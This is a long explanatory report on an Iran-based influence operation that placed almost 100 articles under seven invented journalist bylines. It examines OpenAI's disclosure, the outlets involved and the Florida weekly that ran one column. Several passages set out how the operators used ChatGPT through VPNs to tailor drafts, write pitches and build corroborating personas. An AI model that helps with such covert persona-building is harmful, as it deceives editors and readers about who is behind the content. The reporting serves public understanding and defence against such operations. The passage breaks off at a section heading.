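# The news outlets that published Iran's "Bogus Bylines" articles, and what reporters found afterwards

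## What was Bogus Bylines, and who was behind it?

Bogus Bylines is OpenAI's name for an Iran-based influence operation that placed articles in online publications under the names of journalists who did not exist. An influence operation is an organised attempt to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it. The operators made up seven Western writers, gave them biographies and in several cases social media accounts, and used ChatGPT to polish the articles and the emails pitching them to editors. Almost 100 of these articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026, mostly about world politics, the Middle East and the conflict between the United States and Iran.

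The operation deceived editors as well as readers, and Mina (2026) notes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that it depended on editors not knowing whom they were dealing with. Mina also warns against assuming that the articles were false. A column can fairly criticize American or Israeli policy even when its byline hides who prepared it.

### What OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI made the operation public on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which covers two groups of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. One group belonged to Bogus Bylines and the other to Dark Clark, a separate Russian operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America.

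The Iranian accounts wrote to ChatGPT mainly in Persian and connected through VPNs, services that hide a user's location by routing the connection through a computer elsewhere. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, says only that the accounts "appeared to originate in Iran". Antoniuk does not explain how OpenAI linked them to Iran despite the VPNs, and the company would have good reason to keep that secret.

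The operators used ChatGPT to revise long English articles, draft pitches (the emails in which a freelance writer offers an article to an editor), write batches of social media comments and report internally on their own performance. The comments presented America as the aggressor, Israel as an unreliable ally and Iran as a victim standing up to pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles on news* (2026). The operators posted them in Persian and English, often only minutes apart. They posted more than two dozen batches of hostile Persian replies under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television station based in Britain, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). Few people reacted to any of these comments.

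OpenAI had seen similar commenting before. Its *STORM-2035* (2025) describes how the company banned another set of accounts, probably linked to Iran, whose operators also prompted ChatGPT in Persian. They generated short comments in English and Spanish, which accounts posing as local residents then posted on X. Getting a full-length article past an editor is much more ambitious, though people did that before chatbots too. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI* notes that the company compared the seven writers to "Alice Donovan", a fictitious journalist from a Russian campaign in 2017. OpenAI's view was that ChatGPT had made some of the work easier.

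It is unclear from OpenAI's wording whether its figure of almost 100 articles counts separate texts or separate appearances. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, quotes OpenAI as saying that the articles were "published or syndicated" under the seven bylines across "roughly a dozen online outlets". A syndication service sends articles to many newspapers to print, so one column can turn up in several places. If OpenAI counted appearances, the operators wrote fewer pieces than the figure suggests.

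### The seven invented writers

The seven were Ericka Feusier, Sophia Gonzalez, Michael Harrison, Ervin B. Hoskins, Alice Johnson, Noah Lamington and Jenny Williams. According to Mina's summary, their biographies mostly described them as freelancers or commentators who followed world affairs, human rights and conflict. Most claimed to be American, and Lamington supposedly lived in New Zealand.

Hoskins is the best documented of them. The operators gave this "American freelance writer" accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, but location information on X and Instagram contradicted the biography. The Straits Times describes screenshots from OpenAI in which X lists a connection through a "West Asia android app" and Instagram gives the account's location as Iran. The Instagram label is more informative because West Asia includes many countries.

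Harrison had profiles on X, Facebook and the blogging site Medium, and Mina reports that the operators asked ChatGPT to write Harrison's professional biography. Coverage of the disclosure has much less detail on how the operators built up the other five personas.

### From the first article to the disclosure

The earliest article OpenAI found dates from July 2025, though the operation may be older. War then broke out between Iran, Israel and the United States, and from March 2026 the articles came faster. The war did not prompt the operation, since at least one invented writer had already been published about eight months earlier. That writer could show editors published work once the subject became urgent.

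Also in March, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, stopped an Iranian campaign to influence public opinion. Iran Journal reports that the name Michael Harrison had already come up then. This is weak evidence, because Antoniuk does not mention it and the name is ordinary enough that a match proves little by itself. But the invented Harrison did have a Facebook profile, which is where Meta would have found him. If this was the same Harrison, Meta came across one of the seven identities about seven months before OpenAI described them all.

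In August 2026 Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account. Late that month it also exposed an Iranian network of dozens of fake Facebook and Instagram accounts that posed as American citizens and used AI to make political content and memes, according to Skai.gr's *Meta* (2026). It is unclear whether Hoskins's account belonged to that network, and the timing is only weak evidence that it did.

According to the dates Iran Journal gives, OpenAI had also banned all of the operation's ChatGPT accounts by August, but the latest article it identified appeared in October. An editor may have held a submission for weeks, or a new paper may have run a syndicated column long after it was first printed. The operators may also have carried on without ChatGPT, or with accounts that OpenAI had not found. The dates alone aren't enough to tell which happened, but the bans did not immediately stop the bylines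 from appearing in print.

The disclosure came on 8 October, about fifteen months after the first known article.

### What only OpenAI could see

Nearly everything known about how the operation worked internally comes from OpenAI, which could read the operators' prompts, the drafts they pasted in, the pitches they requested and the internal reports they compiled. Mina observes that a journalist who starts from the published articles would rarely find any of this. The Council on Foreign Relations makes a similar point about a Russian case in *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, arguing that AI companies should routinely publish what they find because they can see activity that social media platforms and governments may miss.

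OpenAI did not name the publications, but anyone with the seven names can search for them. Reporters did so within days and confirmed that real publications had carried work under those names. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that articles by the invented writer Hoskins appeared on the American site Daily Kos, and that articles by other invented writers appeared in the British-based Middle East Monitor. The Jerusalem Post found more articles elsewhere.

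The published columns don't show that the seven writers were part of the same operation, that any of the columns' authors prompted a chatbot in Persian, or that the person behind Sophia Gonzalez worked with the person behind Noah Lamington. Readers have to take OpenAI's word for these claims. The company has an interest in appearing vigilant about misuse of its product, but the parts of its account that reporters could test have held up.

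Some of the evidence is also disappearing. Hoskins's X and Instagram accounts both appeared to be suspended by the time AFP published its story, so later readers must rely on OpenAI's screenshots for the location labels. NPR reports that Middle East Monitor has taken down its author pages for the invented writers.

### Based in Iran, but working for whom?

OpenAI said the activity "appeared consistent with a commercial actor running a for-hire influence campaign", according to NPR. The company said it could not identify that actor, and it did not attribute the activity to the Iranian government.

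"Consistent with" means that the evidence fits a contractor, but other arrangements could have left the same evidence in ChatGPT. OpenAI also named no client. If a contractor did the work, a ministry, a political faction, or a private backer with strong opinions about the war could have paid for the articles.

Some of the coverage went further than OpenAI did. The Jerusalem Post opened its story by saying that Iran had used AI to create the fake journalists, under a headline saying that Iran spread "disinformation". The AFP story in The Straits Times treats the disclosure as an example of what "state actors" can do with widely available tools. OpenAI's statements don't support either description of the Iranian case, because OpenAI did not say that the state directed the operation. It placed the operation in Iran, for which the evidence is fairly good (the company's own account data, the Persian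 prompts and the Instagram label), and offered a best guess about the type of organisation behind it.

It is still reasonable to suspect the Iranian government. The comments cast Iran as the victim, and the articles multiplied once Iran was at war with the two countries they criticised. The government would plainly have wanted this, but so would a private sponsor who shared its view of the war, and a hired firm would have written much the same text for either. The content is decent evidence that the operators were on Iran's side, but it does little to show who paid them.

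The operators' internal reports are weak evidence of whether a commercial firm or government officials ran the network. The reports measured success by counting the views of the posts the operators had commented under, not how many people had seen the comments themselves, a method that OpenAI called misleading, according to Iran Journal. A firm could have inflated its results this way to justify its invoice, but an official could have done the same to impress a superior. OpenAI may have had stronger evidence in the prompts. It has passed information about the network to the relevant authorities, who might be able to trace money or registration records that a chatbot company cannot.

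OpenAI lacked evidence linking Bogus Bylines to a state, and other Iranian cases do not supply it. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published an investigation of several Iran-related operations. In some of them, state-aligned organisations disguised where political material came from. In another, an operator gave Claude roughly 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate the activist's writing. Mina, who compares the two companies' findings, says that different actors were responsible and that there is no evidence of a single operation.

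## How did the operators prepare an article for an editor?

The operators tailored their articles to particular outlets. OpenAI blocks access to ChatGPT from Iran, so they first had to connect through a VPN. They then gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked how well it met one outlet's submission guidelines, such as those on length and subject. ChatGPT suggested revisions, which the operators could approve or reject. Finally, ChatGPT wrote the pitch email. Mina gives the steps in this order. Presumably the operators sent the email and dealt with any reply themselves.

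The operators wrote their instructions in Persian, which suggests that they found it harder to write in the language of the articles. It is unclear how closely they read the revisions, but because approval was a separate step, they could still reject a change that softened the argument or got a fact wrong.

Checking a draft against the guidelines probably helped the operators get it accepted. According to Iran Journal, they offered their work to small and medium-sized online outlets around the world. An editor with little time is more likely to take a column that already has the right length and tone than one that needs changes. A clean draft also lets the invented writer avoid a long correspondence or a phone call, in which an editor might notice that something is wrong. Mina contrasts this method with indiscriminate propaganda, because the operators were tailoring their text to how real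 publications choose what to print.

### Who wrote the first drafts?

News reports disagree about whether AI wrote the articles or only edited them. NPR says the operators used the invented writers to "pitch and polish" long articles. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026) uses the phrase "edit and pitch", and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) uses "refine". But *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of the Washington Post's story, calls the articles AI-generated. According to i24NEWS, Middle East Monitor also called them AI-generated when it removed some of them.

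There is better evidence that the operators used ChatGPT to edit the articles than to write them. Even Сизов describes them asking ChatGPT to adjust an existing English article, which matches Mina's account. The two uses are easy to confuse because the same accounts did have ChatGPT write other things from scratch, including pitches and social media comments.

It is still unclear where the drafts came from. A fluent writer could have produced them, someone could have written them in Persian and put them through translation software, or the operators could have used another chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) warns that the people behind such operations may use different AI models at different stages. OpenAI sees only what passes through its own products, so if the operators never asked ChatGPT for a first draft, that is weak evidence that a human wrote it.

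The arguments against the war probably didn't come from ChatGPT either. In the known routine, somebody had already picked a subject, taken a position and chosen an outlet before the operators asked ChatGPT to assess a draft. It may have sharpened a point or cut a weak one while revising, but a reader of the finished column can't tell whether it did.

The problem with the articles was that the operators deceived editors about who was behind them. A genuine freelancer whose first language isn't English could use ChatGPT for every step of this routine, at any outlet that allows it, without deceiving anyone.

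### How Michael Harrison came to look like a journalist

The operators prepared for editors who might want to know about an article's author. Michael Harrison, for example, had a biography from ChatGPT and profiles on Medium, X and Facebook. He also had articles in Middle East Monitor, according to Сизов.

An editor who got a pitch from Harrison and searched for the name might find a biography, several profiles and some published articles, as Mina points out, and they would all seem to confirm one another. But the biography and the profiles came from the same people as the pitch, so several profiles that agree are hardly better evidence than one. A Medium profile is especially weak evidence, because anyone can open an account there and post articles without asking an editor.

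The articles in Middle East Monitor would carry more weight, since someone outside the operation chose to publish them. Another outlet's editor could reasonably assume that an editor there had dealt with Harrison and found nothing wrong. But that first editor may simply have liked the article, in which case the second is relying on a check that nobody made. The first acceptance is the hardest to get, because each one gives the next editor another reason to trust Harrison's name.

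The Hoskins posts on Daily Kos ran on its community platform, where registered users publish without an editor's prior approval. The operators could therefore easily get a link on a well-known American site. An editor who looked closely would see that the posts were in the community section, but the operators could leave that out when they listed past publications in a pitch.

The Florida weekly that ran a Hoskins column also printed an author photo. Сизов reports that OpenAI's online verification tool identified the photo as made with OpenAI's own image software. The banned accounts probably made the photo, but the tool's result doesn't prove it.

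The supposed occupations also helped. Сизов lists freelance writers, political analysts and peace advocates. i24NEWS describes an anti-war activist called "Erwin Hawkins", almost certainly a garbled spelling of Ervin Hoskins. People in these jobs often have no employer for an editor to call, and it would not seem strange for a peace advocate to write against a war.

It is hard to know how often any of this persuaded an editor to publish an article. David Adlerstein, who publishes the Florida weekly, ran the Hoskins column without looking into its author because it came from an organisation that had supplied the paper for years. The profiles would have mattered more to an editor who received a pitch from a stranger.

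### Comments and internal reports

Some of the social media comments dealt with American domestic politics, though more were about the war, according to The Jerusalem Post. i24NEWS reports that some comments promoted articles the operators had placed. These articles gave the commenting accounts something respectable to link to. The comments can't have given the articles much extra publicity, because most got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts, according to Iran Journal.

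The internal reports made the commenting look far more successful than it was by counting the views of the posts above the comments. If half a million people saw a post and ten read the comment below it, the comment would count as half a million views. The Jerusalem Post quotes OpenAI as saying that both Bogus Bylines and the Russian operation, Dark Clark, used "questionable or outright deceitful methodologies" to exaggerate their effectiveness.

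The Russians used ChatGPT mainly to report to their superiors, while the Iranians also used it on what they published. A placed article may have been the easiest result to report honestly, since whoever was paying could click a link and see it on a real site.

### What did AI add?

According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said that the Russian and Iranian operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". But The Jerusalem Post reports that OpenAI also said AI gave such operators greater scale, efficiency, linguistic fluency and editorial ability. The evidence from Bogus Bylines supports the claim about fluency fairly well, but hardly supports the claim about scale.

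The operators preferred to give instructions in Persian, but they got editors to publish long columns in English. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped them create language that "looked and felt and read authentic". He said an Iranian operation like this would have struggled a lot more a few years ago. He is probably right, but OpenAI's evidence doesn't show how much AI improved the writing, because the drafts were already in English before ChatGPT revised them. Comparing the drafts with the published columns would be the best test, but readers can see only the published versions. If another AI model wrote or translated the drafts, AI did more for the operation's English than OpenAI could observe.

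It is clearer that ChatGPT helped with house rules, since the operators asked it to, but this help is less impressive because any competent freelancer can follow submission guidelines. It saved the operators a little time on each pitch, which added up because they were writing as seven authors for a dozen outlets, each with its own rules. It would also have made it quicker to rework a column that one editor had turned down and offer it to another.

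The operators produced almost 100 articles in about fifteen months, which is six or seven a month, or roughly one a month for each invented writer. Two human columnists filing every week would have written more, so the volume isn't good evidence that AI helped. The faster pace from March 2026 isn't good evidence either, because the war gave the operators more reason to write about Iran and editors more reason to want such columns.

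The number of pitches would be a better measure of how much ChatGPT helped. It saved the operators an enormous amount of work if they sent thousands of pitches to get 100 articles published, but a couple of people could have written 150 without it.

Invented freelancers could get published even before ChatGPT, which "Alice Donovan" predates by five years. In 2025 Business Insider and Wired removed a series of probably AI-generated articles published under the name Margaux Blanchard. Сизов notes that it was unclear who was behind Blanchard. The case suggests that large newsrooms are also vulnerable, and that one invented freelancer with plausible copy may be enough to fool them.

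The most effective thing about Bogus Bylines was the decision to go through real publications. People could have made that decision without ChatGPT, and having a chatbot isn't enough to get an article past an editor. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes an earlier group of accounts in Iran whose operators had ChatGPT generate long articles. OpenAI found these on five websites, some of which Microsoft had already identified as part of the operation. Those operators seem to have relied on AI for more of the writing than the people behind Bogus Bylines did, but an article on an operation's own site doesn't have to be pitched to an editor and doesn't benefit from another publication's reputation.

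The Iranian operators could also have got good English without ChatGPT, by hiring people. Dark Clark's fake think tank had employees in Latin America who, according to OpenAI, did not know that they were working for a Russian group. Recruits like these know the local language and politics, but they expect to be paid, and they may ask awkward questions or talk to a reporter. ChatGPT meant that the Iranian operators needed such people less.

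But Linvill said the Russians' use of AI "helped get them caught", and the same is probably true of the Iranians. Their prompts let OpenAI read the drafts, the pitches and Harrison's biography together. A hired bilingual editor could have fixed the same sentences without leaving a copy with an American company.

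## Which outlets published the articles, and what did the articles say?

At least eight named outlets published articles from the operation. Most are American opinion sites that were already critical of US foreign policy. The list is incomplete, since OpenAI found about a dozen outlets. It probably also leans towards American ones, because American newsrooms did much of the early reporting.

Some of the eight outlets are easier to confirm than others. The publisher of the Port St. Joe Star, a Florida weekly, confirmed running a Hoskins column, and Daily Kos and Middle East Monitor responded publicly about the articles on their sites. Antiwar.com published *The Iran War and the Collapse of Western Moral Credibility* (2026) under the name Jenny Williams. *Iranian campaign planted fake articles in real U.S. publications using ChatGPT* (Mark, 2026) lists the same title among the operation's AI-assisted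 articles. The byline alone proves little, since many real people have that name.

The evidence for CounterPunch, a left-wing American magazine, is the biography on its author page, *Ervin Hoskins*, which introduces Hoskins in exactly the same words as a column on the site of PeaceVoice, the syndication service that supplied the Florida paper. The evidence for Common Dreams, an American news and opinion site, is mainly the name, which few other writers are likely to share. Its author page, *Ericka Feusier*, describes a freelance writer who covers the Middle East and US relations with Europe and the Indo-Pacific.

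Geopolitical Monitor, a Canadian site for analysis of international affairs, also published the operation's work. Blank cells in the table mark unknown details.

| Outlet | Country | Kind of outlet | Invented writer | Date and subject | How it came in | Response after 8 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antiwar.com | US | Anti-war news and opinion site | Jenny Williams | 25 March 2026; Western double standards over Iran | | |
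| Common Dreams | US | Progressive news and opinion site | Ericka Feusier | | | |
| CounterPunch | US | Left-wing magazine | Ervin Hoskins | By June 2026; Jared Kushner and Iran policy | | |
| Daily Kos | US | Progressive site with a community platform | Ervin Hoskins | | Posted on the community platform | Pointed out that the articles ran on the community platform |
| Geopolitical Monitor | Canada | Analysis site | | | | |
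| Middle East Monitor | Britain | News and opinion site | Ervin Hoskins, Michael Harrison | | | Removed some articles and the author pages |
| PeaceVoice | US | Syndication service | Ervin Hoskins | 12 June 2026; Jared Kushner and Iran policy | | Tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions |
| Port St. Joe Star | US | Weekly newspaper | Ervin Hoskins | Consequences of the war with Iran | Through PeaceVoice | |

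### How many outlets were there?

Mina puts the number at more than a dozen, while Iran Journal and Mark both say about a dozen, closer to OpenAI's "roughly a dozen". Radio Farda (2026), the Persian-language service of the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, gives exactly 12. This probably isn't a separate count, since "roughly a dozen" could easily become "twelve" when translated into Persian.

*Iran Didn't Need to Buy an American Newspaper*, a Substack post by Brodsky (2026), counts at least 20. It was online by 9 October, the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

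Republication is the most likely explanation for the gap, but this is uncertain because OpenAI's total covers syndicated articles and should already include at least some reprints. Still, PeaceVoice sends its columns to newspapers, and OpenAI could easily have missed a few small ones, or counted PeaceVoice once and left out the papers it supplies.

One Hoskins column, about Donald Trump's son-in-law Jared Kushner, shows why the articles can be hard to count. PeaceVoice published it in June 2026. CounterPunch listed what seems to be the same column as "Jared Kushner and the Privatization of America's Iran Strategy", and Mark gives a similar article the title "Is America's Iran Policy Being Privatized? The Jared Kushner Question". Counting by headline would give two articles, even though the texts might turn out to be the same.

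Brodsky may also have included sites where anyone can publish, such as Medium. Some matches may be real writers with the same names, since a search for Alice Johnson or Michael Harrison is bound to turn some up. Anyone extending the list could therefore wrongly accuse a real journalist of working for an Iranian influence operation.

About a dozen is the better-supported figure, but I expect the true number is higher because reprints in small papers are hard to find.

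Almost 100 articles would average about eight per outlet across 12 outlets, or five across 20, so some outlets must have run several. In June 2026 CounterPunch's author page listed only one article by Hoskins, so other outlets probably ran many more than the average. If a large share were posts on Daily Kos, the operators deceived far fewer editors than there were articles.

### How did the articles get in?

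The operators could post the Hoskins articles on the Daily Kos community platform without going through an editor, so these posts are not evidence of careless vetting.

Antiwar.com, Common Dreams, CounterPunch, Middle East Monitor and Geopolitical Monitor all take articles from outside contributors, and an editor normally decides what to run. The operators presumably tailored their pitches to sites like these. It is unclear how many editors rejected a pitch, or how many questioned the supposed author before accepting one.

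These sites were sensible targets. Antiwar.com has opposed American wars since the 1990s, and Common Dreams advertises "progressive opinion" on its front page. Their editors would expect real freelancers to send them essays against a war with Iran, so the opinions in the articles gave them no reason to be suspicious. Sharing those opinions made the sites easier to deceive, but it doesn't make them accomplices.

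The Port St. Joe Star got its column through PeaceVoice, so the operators did not need to pitch it to the paper. PeaceVoice may also have supplied the Kushner column to CounterPunch, or the operators may have sent the same text and biography to both. CounterPunch deserves less blame if the column came from PeaceVoice, because an editor can reasonably expect an established service to know its author, but has nobody else to rely on when a stranger submits a column.

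### Two of the articles

Most of the articles were about international politics, and two dealt with Australia. The Williams essay and the Kushner column are useful examples because readers can follow their arguments in full. But they are only two of almost 100 articles, and Mark chose both titles as examples of provocative ones, so the others may be milder.

The Williams essay appeared on 25 March 2026, the month the operation sped up. Its unidentified author argues that Western governments condemn Iran's retaliation while ignoring the attack that came before it. International law lets a country defend itself against an armed attack, and the author thinks Western officials apply this rule only when it suits them. The author also claims that these officials react at once to trouble in energy markets but say little when Iranian civilians die. The author sees the same double standard in Gaza,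 and describes Western support for Israel as active political alignment rather than reluctant backing for a difficult ally.

The legal argument is partly right. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, but the author leaves out that self-defence must also be necessary and proportionate. The omission matters because someone could think the first attack was illegal and still object to how Iran responded.

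The rest of the essay mainly complains about what Western officials say, but it doesn't name any officials, quote their statements or give casualty figures. Readers who already distrust Western governments will probably agree with it, but it offers no evidence to persuade anyone else.

The author tries not to sound like a spokesman for Iran. He or she writes that the argument doesn't require "romanticizing the Iranian state or denying its own coercive conduct", but never describes any of that conduct. Near the end of the essay, which itself came from a covert influence operation, the author writes that the low opinion of the West in much of the world "did not emerge from propaganda alone".

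The Kushner column is much better. In it, Hoskins (2026) asks whether private business has become mixed up with American policy on Iran. During Trump's first term, Kushner worked on the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states. His private equity firm, Affinity Partners, later received $2 billion from Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

The author backs this up with specific claims:

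- House investigators opened an inquiry into the Saudi investment in 2022.
- Reuters reported that Affinity was managing $4.8 billion by the end of 2024, after more money came in from the Gulf.
- In April 2026 the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee opened a wider inquiry into Kushner's foreign ties.
- Axios reported in the same month that Kushner and Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff were going to Pakistan for talks about Iran.

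The column says the overlap between Kushner's diplomacy and investments "does not prove corruption", and it includes Kushner's defence that the business dealings were legal. It also accepts that American hostility towards Iran is much older than his involvement. It concludes that Iran policy may be getting more private and less accountable to the public.

The column never identifies a decision on Iran that would have been different without the Gulf money. It also treats closeness to Saudi Arabia and pressure on Iran as parts of the same policy, without mentioning that Saudi Arabia restored diplomatic relations with Iran in 2023, and it is not obvious that a Saudi investor would want a harder line. But opinion columns often have gaps like these in their arguments, and an American critic of Kushner could have written nearly all of this one in good faith.

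The false byline matters more here than for the Williams essay. The author complains that Americans can't see whose private interests are shaping policy on Iran, but the byline hid the fact that the column came from an operation based in Iran. Many readers would have wanted to know that before deciding how far to trust the column.

The two articles are also subtler than the operation's social media comments, which called Israel an unreliable ally. Neither author makes that claim. The Williams essay is about the West protecting Israel, and the Kushner column is about American policy becoming too closely tied to Israel and Saudi Arabia. Both authors ask for things many Americans already want, such as consistency about international law and openness about conflicts of interest, and neither asks the reader to admire the Iranian government.

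### Were the articles false?

Reporters have shown that the journalists named in the bylines were invented, but nobody seems to have found a factual falsehood in the articles themselves. Some of the coverage could suggest that the operators also made up events. The Jerusalem Post called the articles "hoaxes" in a headline, Radio Farda called the material fake in its headline, and Stauffer (2026) used the word "disinformation" in the title *OpenAI Disrupts Iranian Operation Using AI to Impersonate Journalists, Spread Disinformation*.

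The Kushner column gets its basic facts right, since the Saudi investment and the 2022 House inquiry are both on the public record. The Williams essay contains very little that a fact-checker could test. It argues that the first attack on Iran was illegal, which is a legal question, and that Western governments are hypocrites, which is largely a matter of opinion.

This is not good evidence that the other articles were accurate. Probably no one has checked all of them, and some may well contain errors or made-up claims. An article can also mislead by leaving things out, as the Williams essay does by mentioning Iran's own conduct only in passing.

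The biographies, however, made false factual claims. PeaceVoice and CounterPunch described Hoskins as "an American freelance writer", and Antiwar.com described Williams as "an independent American journalist". These descriptions affect how much weight readers give to the opinions in the articles.

According to a better description that Stauffer quotes, presumably from OpenAI, the operators used the invented writers "to launder geopolitical, conflict-related messaging into their target audiences". Laundering something means hiding where it came from. The thing itself can be real, as the money usually is in money laundering.

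### How did the outlets respond?

Daily Kos responded that the articles had appeared on its community platform, according to Mina. This is a fair answer to the charge that its editors were careless, but it is less helpful to readers, who may have followed a link without noticing which part of the site they were on.

Middle East Monitor went further by removing some of the articles, which it called AI-generated, and taking down the invented writers' author pages. Removing an article keeps new readers from taking its author for a real person, but people who have already read it may never learn that the author was invented. Removal also makes it harder to check what the article said. It would have been better to leave the text up under a prominent note that its author did not exist, especially if nothing else in it was wrong.

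The bylines would have been just as misleading if a human had written every word of these articles, so "AI-generated" also isn't the most important thing to tell readers about them. PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and it tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, but those rules don't by themselves establish who a contributor is.

Mina reports in general terms that publications removed material or reviewed their procedures. It is unclear whether Geopolitical Monitor, Antiwar.com, Common Dreams or CounterPunch did either. They may have removed articles or added notes without announcing it, so it would be unfair to accuse them of ignoring the problem.

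## How did a column by an invented writer reach a Florida weekly?

The Port St. Joe Star probably had no contact with the people behind Ervin Hoskins. PeaceVoice offered the paper a Hoskins column, and the publisher, David Adlerstein, ran it without checking the author. Adlerstein explained the decision in an email to the Washington Post. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised the Post's story on 9 October 2026, the day after OpenAI's disclosure.

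The Post also reported a statement from Tom Hastings, the founding director of PeaceVoice. This placement is the best documented because both the supplier and the paper have commented on it.

### A column about the cost of the war

The Star is a tiny weekly in Gulf County, which has about 15,000 residents, according to Сизов. Adlerstein describes the area as very Republican.

The column appeared on the paper's website on 22 September 2026 under the title "The Cost of American Power in the Iran War". It warned that Americans would keep paying for the war after the fighting ended. Many of the operation's other articles also described how the war was harming Americans.

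The warning is reasonable. Wars usually keep costing money after the fighting stops, because governments have to care for injured veterans and pay interest on their loans. A reader could accept this without sympathizing with Iran, so the subject suited a paper in a Republican county much better than Jenny Williams's essay on Western hypocrisy would have.

### Why Adlerstein chose it

PeaceVoice had been sending the Star material for years, but Adlerstein usually didn't print it because of the local politics, he told the Post. He found the Hoskins column thought-provoking, and it wasn't a harsh attack on Donald Trump, which would have been a problem for many of his readers. Because he already had a relationship with PeaceVoice, he saw no need to check where the column came from or who wrote it.

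Adlerstein knew PeaceVoice mainly as a sender of columns he turned down. Years of receiving them would have shown him that the organisation was real and what its politics were, but not how carefully it checked its contributors. Mina's shorter account says that he thought the column suited his readers and relied on an established relationship. That is accurate, but it could suggest that the Star regularly ran PeaceVoice columns without trouble.

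Adlerstein considered a column's tone and how his readers would take it, and he was willing to reject columns that failed on either count. The Hoskins column passed because it was moderate. The operators may have kept it mild to appeal to editors like him, but it is simpler to suppose that he picked one that wouldn't anger his readers from the columns PeaceVoice had been offering him for years. He would have printed this kind of column even if most of the operation's articles were much angrier.

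The operators probably did not set out to reach Port St. Joe, and they may not have heard of the Star until it ran the column. They only needed to get the column into PeaceVoice, which then offered it to the paper. The Star was an unusual outlet for this operation. Most of the other known outlets were opinion sites whose readers already tended to distrust American foreign policy, while many of the Star's readers supported the president who was fighting the war.

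### How Hoskins got into PeaceVoice

PeaceVoice is a small liberal think tank and syndication service in Oregon. Some of its contributors are easy to identify. An author page on Common Dreams describes Patrick Hiller as a conflict scholar syndicated by PeaceVoice, a professor, and the director of the Jubitz Family Foundation's War Prevention Initiative. An editor who wondered about Hiller could call the foundation. Hoskins's biography named no employer, but an editor used to seeing academics among PeaceVoice's contributors might well assume that the organisation knew its freelancers too.

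Adlerstein does not mention an email from Hoskins, so the Star probably never received one of the pitches that ChatGPT wrote for the operators. If a pitch helped place this column, it most likely went to PeaceVoice, where somebody had to submit the text. It is unclear whether the operators asked ChatGPT to write a pitch specifically for PeaceVoice.

The pitch may not have mattered much by September. PeaceVoice had published Hoskins's column about Jared Kushner on 12 June, more than three months before the Star ran the one about the cost of the war. The first submission would have been the best time to ask who Hoskins was. After that, Hoskins was an existing contributor, so a new column would have needed little more than a short note.

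PeaceVoice already had a policy against AI, according to Hastings. If the operators prepared the columns for PeaceVoice in the way OpenAI describes, they ignored it. An editor would find it hard to enforce such a policy against a contributor who lies, especially if ChatGPT only revised an ordinary English draft.

It is unclear whether PeaceVoice tried to confirm that Hoskins existed. It may have asked for earlier articles, looked at the social media profiles or exchanged several emails with the operators. Hoskins could have passed all of these checks, so being fooled doesn't prove that PeaceVoice checked nothing.

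### What PeaceVoice said afterwards

PeaceVoice said it had not known about the deception, and there is no good reason to doubt this. The operators needed PeaceVoice to believe Hoskins was real, and telling anyone there the truth would have risked exposure. They had also placed Hoskins's work on Daily Kos, where they didn't need PeaceVoice's help.

Hastings said that PeaceVoice tightened its AI ban after OpenAI contacted him. So although OpenAI did not publicly name the outlets, it did contact at least one organisation that had distributed the articles. The Post could match the byline on the Star's column to OpenAI's list, and OpenAI's verification tool identified the author photo as AI-made. OpenAI's message to Hastings strengthens the case that the column came from the operation, because it suggests that the company had separately traced Hoskins's work to PeaceVoice.

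If Iran Journal's dates are right, OpenAI had banned the operators' accounts by August, and Meta removed Hoskins's Instagram account the same month. The Star ran the column at least three weeks later. Adlerstein could not have known about the bans, because OpenAI did not publish the seven names until October.

It is unclear when OpenAI contacted Hastings, but it was probably after the column had gone out, since PeaceVoice would hardly have kept offering Hoskins's work once it knew. An earlier warning might have kept the column out of the Star. Secrecy was no longer a good reason to wait, because the operators would have noticed that their accounts had stopped working. But OpenAI may have needed those weeks to find out where the articles had gone, and it may not have known in August that PeaceVoice was involved.

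Adlerstein answered the Post's questions openly and did not claim to have made checks that he hadn't. It is unclear whether the Star has removed the column or told its readers about the author. A correction would matter more in the Star than on a website with readers around the world, because people in Gulf County who saw the column in the paper may never see the Post's story.

### Did other papers print it?

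Other papers may have run the same column, but none is known to have. PeaceVoice would have had little reason to offer it only to the Star. Adlerstein rarely used PeaceVoice's work and still accepted this piece, so an editor who printed its columns regularly would have been at least as likely to take it. But a service can send a column to many papers and have hardly any of them print it.

According to Newsroom America and Сизов, the Post's story also said that at least 20 outlets were involved, a figure both attribute to OpenAI. Brodsky's count of 20 therefore probably came from the Post and not from a separate search, which makes it more credible than one blogger's estimate. It also fits Mina's summary, which says OpenAI found the articles at more than a dozen outlets. It is harder to reconcile with "roughly a dozen", which AFP quotes from OpenAI. Unless OpenAI explains how it counted, "between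 a dozen and 20 or so" is the safest description.

The Star's single column was a small part of the operation's output. Middle East Monitor published at least 21 articles, more than a fifth of the total, under the names of Hoskins, Michael Harrison, Jenny Williams and Alice Johnson, according to Сизов. Middle East Monitor and Daily Kos told the Post they had removed the invented writers' articles and were reviewing their procedures.

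### Who was supposed to check Hoskins?

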